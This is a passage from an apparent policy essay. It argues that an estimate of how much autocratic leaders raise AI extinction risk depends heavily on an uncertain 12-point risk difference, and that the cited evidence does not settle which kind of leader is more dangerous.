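The calculation is only as reliable as the 12-point difference, though. The average also falls from 48 million deaths to about 10 million if China's lag means that its racing would add 1 point to the risk of extinction instead of 5. And if an unchecked ruler is more careful than a party committee because he distrusts a technology he can't control, the difference is negative and his power saves lives. Wright's within-country test and the network model of disputes are both consistent with no effect even on war. The stakes are a good reason to study how particular leaders think about AI, but they aren't evidence about which kind of leader is more dangerous.
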